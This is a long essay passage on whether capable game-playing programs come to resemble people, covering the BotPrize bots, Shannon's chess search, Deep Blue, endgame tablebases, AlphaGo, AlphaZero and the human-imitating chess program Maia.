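*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) introduced the BotPrize, a contest that tested behaviour without conversation. It was held inside Unreal Tournament 2004, a game in which players run around an arena shooting one another. Some players were human and others were bots, the name for programs that play such games. From 2010 each player also carried a "judging gun" for tagging an opponent as human or bot. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of these tags that were "human", and the target was 50%.

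Two bots reached it in 2012. In *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report ratings of 52.2% for MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, and 51.9% for their own bot, UT^2. The next best bot scored 36%. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) reports that the human players averaged only 40%.

These results are weak evidence that the bots seemed more human than the people did. MirrorBot's rating corresponds to 12 "human" votes out of 23 and UT^2's to 14 out of 27, so one fewer vote would have put either bot below 50%. The 50% target was also strange, because most people missed it too. In 2010, only two of the seven human entries rated above it. People also had little reason to seem human. Under the 2010 rules, a player who correctly tagged an opponent killed that opponent and gained ten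 points, while a wrong guess killed the player who made it. A person who looked like a bot was therefore safer, and if the 2012 contest kept this rule, it may partly explain the humans' 40% rating.

Both winning bots copied human behaviour directly. Schrum and colleagues' *UT^2* describes recording people's positions as they explored each arena alone. When the bot got stuck or had no more useful action to take, it followed the nearest recorded path from point to point. The team left out recordings of fights, because dodging looks odd when there is no opponent. MirrorBot copied a player in the match, which TechRaptor's *Unreal Turing Test* describes as "borrowing" that player's humanness.

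The UT^2 team developed the bot's fighting behaviour with neuroevolution, which repeatedly makes random changes to neural networks and keeps the ones that perform best. They selected networks that dealt damage, avoided damage and didn't bump into walls. Schrum told UT Austin News that a bot which evolves only to eliminate its enemies will develop perfect aim, "which is not very human-like". The team therefore made the bot's shots less accurate when it or its target was moving and when the target was far away. They also ruled out some moves that players would recognise as typical of a bot, such as backing into a wall.

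In an account from UT Austin, Miikkulainen said that a network evolved to fight well also acted much like a person, so the team didn't need to reward similarity to recordings of people. This gives some support to the second conditional, but only because the team had imposed roughly human limits on aim and movement, within which good tactics may resemble human ones. By Schrum's account, a more capable bot would have been less convincing without those limits.

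The BotPrize bots were also more capable than the chatbots, since they had to move and fight in a three-dimensional arena, but the prize did not depend on how well they did this. *AI Evaluation* (2014) questions whether imitation is a practical way to evaluate systems meant to perform a task.

### How much a restricted pass can show

Dennett's quick-probe assumption requires an interrogator who can ask about anything, and the judges in these cases could not. The psychiatric interviews and the 1991 contest were limited to narrow topics, and the shooting game involved no conversation. ELIZA's therapist, PARRY's patient and Goostman's schoolboy lowered the judges' expectations, so a poor answer was weak evidence that they were dealing with a machine. Some programs also imitated human weaknesses, such as typing errors or unsteady aim. The others benefited from short conversations, because a judge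 can attribute one strange reply to a persona much more easily than many.

These cases refute the first conditional if "hard to tell from people" includes passing any test with any judges. PARRY is the clearest counterexample. It chose its sentences from lists, yet psychiatrists reading the transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from people. But the cases do not refute the claim that a program must be highly capable to pass as human under long questioning by an expert who can ask about anything. None of these programs did that, and Shieber reports that computer experts could easily pick out the programs of 1991. Researchers can check whether a test is too easy by entering ELIZA in it, as some have done in recent experiments with language models.

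## Chess computers and the turn from human methods to search, from 1950

The programs that passed for people before 2014 had little ability. Chess is a good place to look for programs with high ability and little human-likeness, because most makers of chess programs wanted only to win. For a long time, though, many researchers thought a program would have to think somewhat like a person to play chess well.

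Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, wrote that chess made a good test because people generally believed that playing it skilfully requires thinking. A strong chess machine would therefore force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by "thinking". In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years (Chess Programming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*), but it took forty years.

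The expectation was reasonable, given how many positions a game can reach. Shannon assumed that a player typically has 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. People evidently consider far fewer. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In one result that Shannon reproduces, a master examined 16 variations and only 44 positions. The longest variation was nine half-moves (moves by one side) long.

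In 1973, William Chase and Simon suggested how masters manage with so little calculation. They showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner, but most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. Masters apparently recognise familiar groups of pieces and use them to find a few promising moves. Shannon had already guessed that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations.

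Shannon described two kinds of program. A type A program examines every line of play to a fixed depth. A type B program examines only promising lines but follows them further, until the position is fairly quiet. He expected type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side requires scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes even at a million positions a second.

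Type B is closer to what de Groot's master did, but Shannon preferred it only because he thought it would play better. He warned against designing the strategy "in our own image". A computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought it should calculate more than people do.

### Minimax and alpha-beta search

Both types of program score the positions at the end of each line with an evaluation function. Shannon's example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracts half a point for certain weak pawns and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The program then subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favours White.

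Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest score in each row below comes from a diagram in Shannon's paper, and the other scores are invented.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +5, +2 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, +8 | −6 |

Minimax search assumes that Black will choose the lowest score available, so White should choose the move whose lowest score is highest. That move is A, with a value of +1. C can lead to +8, but a competent opponent won't allow it. In a deeper tree, the program works backwards from the final positions, taking the lowest value wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

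Alpha-beta pruning finds the same value while scoring fewer positions. After the program scores the three replies to A, White is guaranteed at least +1. The first reply to B scores −7. Black can choose that reply, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores +3, which doesn't rule C out, but the second scores −6, which does, so the program skips the third. In total, it scores six positions instead of nine.

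The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it takes B first, then C, then A, it has to score all nine positions. With the best possible order and b moves in every position, a search of d half-moves (for even d) needs to score only

2b^(d/2) − 1

final positions instead of b^d. For Shannon's 30 moves and six half-moves, this is about 54,000 instead of 729 million. No real program orders its moves perfectly, but the savings are still large. In a search of three half-moves, Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, found that alpha-beta cut the number of positions visited from 46,828 to 9,050.

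Newell and Simon, who hoped to learn about human thought, were among several people who independently invented alpha-beta pruning. The technique helped make it practical for computers to play chess in a way very different from how people play.

### Searching everything

Early programmers mostly shared Shannon's preference for type B. Mac Hack Six, a selective program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1967, was better than most casual players, according to *Computer Chess and Search*. But the rules that selective programs used to choose plausible moves could overlook important tactics, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*. A sacrifice, for example, can look like a blunder until several moves later.

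These errors accumulate with depth. If a program wrongly discards an essential move one time in twenty, and its errors are independent, it will keep all of a ten-half-move line only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A full-width program, which considers every move, cannot make this error within the depth it searches. Alpha-beta and faster computers let full-width programs search to a respectable depth, and from the 1970s they overtook selective ones, as Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* describes.

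The change was incomplete. Lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) still described the choice between the two types as debated, and later programs combined a broadly type A search with some selectivity. Deep Blue, which played its most famous match that spring, was one of these programs.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996. An improved version beat him by 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Six games are too few to show which was stronger. Under the Elo formula, a score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points, and Kasparov would have won the match if he had won one of the games he lost. But the result does show that Deep Blue was at least close to the best human level.

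*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's designers, reports that the 1997 version used 480 special-purpose chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. At that rate it would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, while de Groot's master examined 44 in total. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives Kasparov's rate as about two positions a second.

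Like strong human players, however, Deep Blue followed some lines much further than others. In three minutes it searched every line to an average depth of about 12 half-moves. If a move left the opponent with only one good reply, Deep Blue gave that line "credit", and it searched lines with enough credit more deeply. In tests on a smaller version of the machine, the designers estimated that some lines reached about 40 half-moves. They had chosen this approach partly because strong players calculate some lines further than any uniform search could reach. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to a player who clearly searched deeper than it did.

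Deep Blue's evaluation function also contained a lot of human knowledge, so the machine resembled a grandmaster more in how it evaluated positions than in how it found moves. The function recognised about 8,000 features, from a piece on a particular square to complicated facts about king safety, and the team set most of their values by hand. According to slides on the chip's design presented at the Hot Chips conference, the team aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books, as well as terms to cover known weaknesses of computers. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped to test the machine and prepare its openings.

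Sources disagree about how much of Deep Blue's strength came from speed alone. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attribute the progress of chess programs mainly to faster hardware and routine software optimisation, and deny that it owed much to anything resembling artificial intelligence. But Campbell and colleagues spent most of the time between the two matches on the evaluation function, because they considered the search good enough already. A grandmaster's account is further evidence that speed was not the only factor. In an excerpt published by Chess Tigers, the grandmaster, who was preparing for a match against the program Deep Fritz planned for 2001, recalls analysing the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop that had none of Deep Blue's special chips. To his "extreme surprise", he found that Fritz played better than Deep Blue had.

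### What Kasparov saw in the moves

Kasparov, though a much better judge of chess than the Loebner judges were of conversation, also misread a machine. In the second game of 1997, Deep Blue played a quiet bishop move (37.Be4) when it could have gone after a pawn with its queen (37.Qb6). According to Klein, Kasparov thought this very unlikely for a computer and suggested that a person had intervened. He wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". He later withdrew the accusation and said he owed the Deep Blue team an apology.

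Klein tested the position on Rebel 8.0, a commercial program from 1996. At first its top choice was to chase the pawn, but after a few hours on a modern computer it switched to the bishop move. The test shows that search and a good evaluation function can produce the move without human help. It doesn't show that ordinary programs of the time would have found it during a game, since a home computer of 1996 would have needed far longer. Deep Blue, however, had far more computing power than a home computer.

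Campbell and colleagues describe one evaluation feature that was critically important in the same game. Rooks are usually most useful on open files, which are columns without pawns. If a pawn blocked a rook but could leave the file by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have on an open file. An opponent could easily take the resulting moves for a long-term plan, although they came partly from an entry in a table.

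Kasparov made a different mistake about a move in the first game. Klein reports that Kasparov and his team wondered why Deep Blue had moved its rook to one square (44...Rd1) instead of another, and concluded that it must have seen a checkmate twenty or more moves away. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the designers, later said that a bug had caused the move. Kasparov had taken a good move for a sign of human help and a programming error for superhuman foresight because he could see only the moves, not how Deep Blue had chosen them.

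### Endings with perfect play

Shannon mentioned that a machine could also play perfect chess by storing the right move for every possible position. He estimated that there are about 10^43 positions, so this "dictionary" is as impractical as Block's table of conversations. But the number is manageable when only a few pieces are left. Two kings and two other pieces can be arranged on the board in at most 64^4 ways, or about 17 million, for each choice of pieces and side to move.

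An endgame tablebase is a dictionary of this kind. A program constructs it by working backwards:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. All remaining positions are draws.

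Deep Blue had tablebases for all positions with five or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and for some with six. They were not critical against Kasparov, but they are the only part of computer chess where we can be sure the play is perfect.

Perfect play is not always intelligible to people. In 1914, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could checkmate a lone king with a king and rook by following explicit rules that anyone could learn. A tablebase, by contrast, contains results without explanations, and in some endings nobody has found rules that summarise them. Lewis Stiller, who supplied some of Deep Blue's tablebases, discovered an ending in which a rook and knight need 243 moves of best play to force a decisive capture against two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé called the moves beyond comprehension.

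Perfect players can also differ from people in easy positions. Suppose eight moves all keep a win, and people nearly always choose the simplest. A program that picks one of the eight at random never makes a mistake, but it matches people only about one time in eight. Deep Blue's designers faced a version of this problem, because their tablebases recorded only whether a position was lost. If several moves led to a draw, Deep Blue used its ordinary evaluation function to choose the most promising one, so the human knowledge in that function still affected its choice between moves that were equal in the tablebase.

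### Do strong players converge?

Deep Blue and tablebases count against the second conditional, but there is also a good argument for it. If a position has only one good move, every sufficiently strong player will find it, whatever their method. We might therefore expect people and programs to agree more often as both improve.

Deep Blue's designers relied on something like this. They summarised 700,000 grandmaster games and gave bonuses of up to half a pawn to moves that grandmasters had played in the same position, on the grounds that a popular move is likely to be good. Rebel is a more direct example, since after a longer search it switched to the move that Kasparov had thought too human for a computer.

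The computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth compared the moves of players at different ratings with the analysis of a strong chess engine. Their model predicts how likely a player is to choose each move, based on how much lower the engine scores it than the best move. Stronger players are more sensitive to small differences between moves and less likely to make large errors, so they agree with the engine more often. Even so, the world's best players match an engine's first choice only a little more than half the time. Some of these disagreements are harmless, because several moves may be almost equally good, and engines don't always agree with each other either.

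This result shows that people become more like engines as they improve. The second conditional depends on whether engines also become more like people as they improve, and there is a limit to this. A program that always chose the same moves as the best human player would be only as strong as that player, so a stronger program must sometimes choose differently. The difference could be small, since one better move at a critical moment can decide a game, but the tablebases show that it can also be very large.

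Most plausibly, a program's play comes to resemble that of the best human players as its strength approaches theirs, then diverges as it gets stronger still. Its resemblance to weaker players presumably peaks earlier. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers have measured agreement with an engine across human ratings much more often than across engine strengths.

The remaining gap between people and engines is large enough to help detect cheating. A player who secretly consults an engine tends to match its moves unusually often, and Regan has developed statistical tests for this. Suppose that, given a player's rating and the positions they faced, we expect them to match the engine on 50% of 400 moves, or 200. If the moves are independent, the standard deviation is 10. A player who matches the engine on 240 moves is four standard deviations above the prediction, which would happen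 by chance about once in 30,000 times. Such unusual ability in a player of known rating is evidence of a machine, whereas Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare gave the judges in 1991 no good reason to think she was one.

The evidence is weaker if investigators check many players. Among 100,000 honest players, about three would do this well by chance, so it matters whether investigators had another reason to suspect the player. The test can also miss careful cheats. If the 400 moves came from 15 games and the player used an engine for one move in each, this would add only about seven or eight matching moves, less than one standard deviation, because the player would have found the engine's move about half the time anyway. But one good move per game could be enough to win several of the games.

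## Programs that taught themselves Go and chess, from 2016

Deep Blue differed from people in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference made its moves unlike theirs. In 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, made a cleaner comparison in the board game Go. Its researchers trained the same neural network twice, once to predict human moves and once by having it play against itself. They measured how often each version chose the same move as professional players and how well it played.

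In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Positions are also harder to evaluate. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but the stones in Go are all alike, and a group that looks strong may be lost fifty moves later. Alpha-beta search had never worked well in Go, and the best programs before 2015 played only at the level of strong amateurs.

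### AlphaGo's training

DeepMind's first successful program, AlphaGo, learned in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict people's moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. On new positions, its first choice was the human move 57.0% of the time. The best result from any other research group was 44.4%.
2. A copy of this network played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves from games it won more probable and the moves from games it lost less probable.
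3. The improved network played millions of games against itself. A second network, the value network, learned from these games to predict the winner from a position.

The second stage trained the network to win instead of matching human moves. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating network it had started from. It did no search, yet it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program of amateur strength that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

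Silver and colleagues compare this 85% with 11% for the best earlier network trained only by imitation. That network came from *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), and AlphaGo's own imitating network was probably stronger. Applying the Elo formula to the results of 85% and 80% suggests that AlphaGo's imitating network could have scored as much as 59% against Pachi. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another, but it suggests that comparing 85% with 11% may greatly exaggerate what self-play added.

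As long as the networks only imitated people, human-likeness and strength increased together. The smallest network that Maddison and colleagues tested matched 37.5% of human moves and won 3.4% of its games against GnuGo, an older program. The largest matched 55.2% and won 97.2%. Imitating better players also helped. The same network won 49% of its games against a fixed opponent when set to play like a 1-dan amateur, and 68% when set to play like a 9-dan. Both results give limited support to the first conditional. If the people being copied play well, a closer copy of them will usually play better.

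### Why the weaker network guided the search better

In its matches AlphaGo also used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the tree of possible moves by running many simulations. In each simulation, the program repeatedly chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, and N is the number of those simulations. T is the total of N over all moves in the position, c is a constant, and P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. The second term is a bonus that makes the search try probable moves early. Each move's bonus shrinks as the search tries that move again. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by combining the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game. At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

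The imitating network supplied better values of P than the stronger policy network did. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. This explanation is plausible. If a network gives 98% of its probability to one move and that move is a mistake, the search will take a long time to explore the alternatives much. A network that gives three good candidates 40%, 30% and 20% may be a better source of suggestions, even though it is a worse player when it has to pick a move by itself.

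The value network, by contrast, gave better evaluations when it was trained on the stronger network's games. AlphaGo therefore combined human-like move suggestions with evaluations learned from self-play. Human-likeness made the program more capable, but only as one component of a system designed to win.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In that match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues call this approach "perhaps closer to how humans play".

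### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, when it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often make this kind of move closer to the edge, but on the fifth line it seemed to offer the opponent too much territory along the edge. Google reported that, based on its data, the chance of a person playing the move was 1 in 10,000.

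AlphaGo took its suggestions from a network that imitated people, but it could still find the move because the search formula's bonus favours moves that have been tried less often. Suppose the search has tried people's favourite move, with P = 0.4, 10,000 times and has never tried a move with P = 0.0001. If c is 1, the favourite's bonus has shrunk to 0.004, while the rare move's bonus has grown to 0.01. If their Q values are equal, the search will try the rare move next, and if the result is good, it will keep returning to that move. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

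Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said that no experienced human player would ever have chosen AlphaGo's move 37. He attributed the move to AlphaGo learning the game for itself, free of human tradition, which is only partly true because this version began by learning from human games.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also weaker evidence of inhuman play than it sounds. Google gave the same figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. And every position has many unlikely moves. If 240 of the 250 legal moves each had a chance of 1 in 10,000, a person would play one of them in 2.4% of positions, or three or four times in a game of 150 moves. Most bad moves are probably much less likely than this, so the true number is lower, but we should still expect people to make a very improbable move now and then. Move 37 and Lee's move 78 were remarkable because they were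 good as well as improbable.

According to Google DeepMind, Lee thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative.

### The same network, trained two ways

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2017, describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner. It starts with random settings and repeats two steps:

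1. The program plays games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. It records how often the search tried each move and who won.
2. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's frequencies, and its predictions towards the actual results. The new network then guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search finds that C works well and uses 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations to explore it. Training then raises the probability of C towards 0.625, its share of the simulations. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network has a stronger player to learn from throughout training. If people mostly choose A, a network trained to imitate them would continue to give A the highest probability.

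After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. To find out how much self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves in games from the online server. They tested both networks, and a larger self-play network trained for 40 days, on a separate set of professional games.

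| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

Silver and colleagues also tracked how often the self-play network matched professional moves and how well it played during its three days of training. It began with random play, which would match about one professional move in 250, and reached 49.0%, compared with 54.3% for the imitating network. The imitating network was stronger at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours. They conclude that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

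The experiment shows that a network can play much better than an otherwise similar one despite being less human-like. According to the errors in the table, the self-play network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, although the text of the manuscript gives the opposite result.

I think the evidence that its strategy was qualitatively different is weaker.

The self-play network had never seen a human move, but its score for matching professionals' moves was about nine-tenths of the way from random play's score to the imitating network's. Maddison and colleagues asked a 6-dan amateur to predict moves from online games, and he was right 52% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.8 points. The positions were different, so the comparison is loose, but the self-play network seems to have matched professionals' moves about as often as a strong human player could predict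 other people's.

The two curves also measure different systems, since the matching scores are for networks without search and the strength ratings are for complete programs that search before each move. Search raised the larger self-play network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. The moves AlphaGo Zero played may therefore have matched people more or less often than the table suggests.

Starting from human games is not necessarily a handicap. Another version, AlphaGo Master, started from human games and then improved by self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and had a rating of 4,858, far above the 3,739 of the version that defeated Lee.

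### Human openings, found and then dropped

In training, AlphaGo Zero discovered some of the joseki, the standard sequences of moves that Go players have worked out for the corners of the board. Silver and colleagues identified five that are common in professional play and recorded when each first appeared in self-play. The program found all five without help.

Its preferences then kept changing. After 10 hours, its preferred corner sequence included a weak move. After 47 hours, it preferred a sequence that begins by invading the corner at the point three lines from each edge, which professionals also play often. It later switched to a new variation of this sequence, and by the end it preferred variants that people had not known. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of a similar program for the board game Hex, suggests that the program dropped the human sequences because it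 had found more effective ones.

We would expect this pattern if programs become more like expert players as they approach expert strength and less like them afterwards. But the results in the table don't fully fit that explanation, because the larger self-play network was stronger than the smaller one and also matched professionals slightly more often. Its openings may have become less human while its other moves became more so, or it may have been better at finding the obvious moves that people and programs both tend to choose.

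AlphaGo Zero learned Go in an order that only partly matched the way people learn it. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence. But it was late to learn ladders, which people learn in their first lessons. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. A person can see that the pattern repeats and follow it to the end by eye. This may be harder for a program that learns from individual positions, because the outcome depends on a stone many moves away.

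### AlphaZero's chess

Later in 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the new program, AlphaZero, played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's more selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", similar to Shannon's type B strategy, which explores only promising moves. AlphaZero still examined far more positions than any person could.

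Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero had discovered the 12 most common openings in an online database of human games and played each one frequently during training. Chess players noticed a resemblance in style too. Klein describes the games as "almost human-like", with sacrifices that brought no immediate gain but a lasting advantage. Klein is probably comparing them with the games of earlier engines, which were known for grabbing material. A program can seem human in this sense because it plays in a way people admire, even if few people could play that way.

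### Human concepts inside the network

Similar moves don't show that AlphaZero represents a position as people do. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside its network, using a method called probing. For a concept such as king safety, it works roughly like this:

1. Take a large set of positions and score the king's safety in each, using a formula from a conventional chess engine.
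2. Run the positions through AlphaZero's network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Look for a weighted sum of these activities that predicts the scores.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a prediction made directly from the board.

The last step matters because some concepts are easy to read off the board. For example, a simple formula can count the bishops from the network's input, so it is unsurprising that another can count them from a later layer. The network has probably computed something relevant to a concept if the concept can be predicted much better from a later layer than from the input.

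McGrath and colleagues found many concepts for which this was true. They repeated the test at different layers and stages of training, and the concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, the network evaluated positions mainly by material, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Human beginners also tend to count pieces before they learn to worry about their king. But AlphaZero's openings did not develop as they had in human chess, and the human concepts never fully accounted for what the network had learned.

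A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. The Hex study used probes but also tested behaviour, to connect concepts in the network to the program's moves.

These concepts may not be distinctively human. Material and king safety matter because of the rules of chess, so any strong player would probably have to track them somehow. That supports the second conditional, but only for the parts of a task with few good ways to succeed.

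### Teaching the rest to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and searched for directions that could explain why AlphaZero chose particular plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system could learn it from examples and use it to choose moves.

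The researchers then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back rank so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried other puzzles based on the same concepts.

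The grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before. Schut and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack but can learn. They suspect that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines the same ideas more freely.

The study tested only four players, and because it compared them with their own earlier results, any improvement could be due to ordinary practice. The filter also removed any concept that another system could not learn, so the study provides little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's play people could never understand. But it does show that people can understand some moves that are foreign to human play, and these moves stop being foreign once grandmasters learn them. In this they differ from the tablebase moves that Krabbé could not understand.

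### People began to play like the programs

In the textbook *Learning to Play*, which has a preface from 2020, Plaat writes that human Go players were studying AlphaGo's games and trying to learn from its unusual moves. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to judge each move, comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves absent from earlier games, and these tended to be better than the novel moves played before the programs appeared.

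This measure is partly circular, because a player who copies a program's favoured moves will score well when a similar program rates them. This is probably not a serious problem, because the programs are so much stronger than people that their ratings are usually right, even though later programs turned out to have weaknesses against unusual strategies. The cause is less certain. The timing suggests that players learned from the programs, but a study of historical games can't rule out other changes in how professionals train.

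If professionals did learn from the programs, what counts as "human-like" play in Go changes over time. Suppose professionals played a certain opening move in 1% of games in 2015 and 30% in 2020. A program that always plays it would match 1% of the earlier games and 30% of the later ones, so it would become more human-like without changing. A program that perfectly imitated the professionals of 2015 would be less human-like by 2020. Anyone who claims that a program is human-like therefore has to specify when the people were playing, as well as who they were.

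The same applies to AlphaGo Zero's score of 49.0%. The professional games in that test date from 2017 or earlier, before players had much time to learn from such programs. On more recent games, the self-play network would probably score higher and the imitating network lower, and their order might even reverse.

This also affects the evidence for the second conditional. If strong programs and strong players agree today, it may be partly because the players copied the programs. To find out whether capability by itself leads to human-like play, we need to compare programs with people who could not have learned from them. AlphaZero's rediscovery of the Ruy Lopez is good evidence because people were playing that opening centuries before chess programs existed.

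## Game programs built to play like people or with people, from 2019

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero matched many human moves, but only as a by-product of learning to win. From 2019 onwards, some research groups built programs to predict what ordinary players would do, including their mistakes. Others built programs for games in which players depend on partners. In these games, a strong program may do badly if it ignores how people play.

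### Maia

Maia is a set of nine chess programs, each trained to imitate players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. Its network design is much like AlphaZero's, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained each version on 12 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Maia predicts the move to which its policy network assigns the highest probability, without any search.

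The researchers compared Maia with two chess engines, each at several strengths. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search and plays worse when its search depth is limited, which is how chess websites usually produce easier opponents. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, and networks from earlier in its training are weaker. The table gives each program's best result on any rating band.

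| Program | Human moves matched | Players' rating band |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Even Maia's lowest score, 46%, equalled the best score of any engine. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, which are harder to predict than good moves.

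Each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players near its own rating band. Every version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players', and its strongest versions predicted moves better than its weaker ones at almost every player level. Limiting Stockfish's search depth makes it lose more games without making its mistakes resemble a beginner's.

These results also provide some of the missing evidence on how human-likeness changes as an engine gets stronger. Leela's strongest version agreed with amateurs more often than its weaker versions did, despite being superhuman. Stockfish's agreement fell at first and then rose. Agreement probably rises with strength because amateurs also find many of the obvious good moves. The gain seems to level off, however, since Stockfish matched people about equally often at depths 11, 13 and 15, despite considerable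 differences in strength. Greater capability made the engines somewhat more human-like, but training on human games had a larger effect.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also added a small tree search to Maia, with ten simulations per move. Its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search makes chess programs stronger, so strength and human-likeness seemed to conflict directly.

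### Better imitators

The nine versions of Maia learned separately, so in the same position one version might predict the right move, the next a blunder, and the next the right move again. People usually improve more steadily than that. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. It matched 53.25% of players' moves on average, while the best single version of Maia matched 51.39%.

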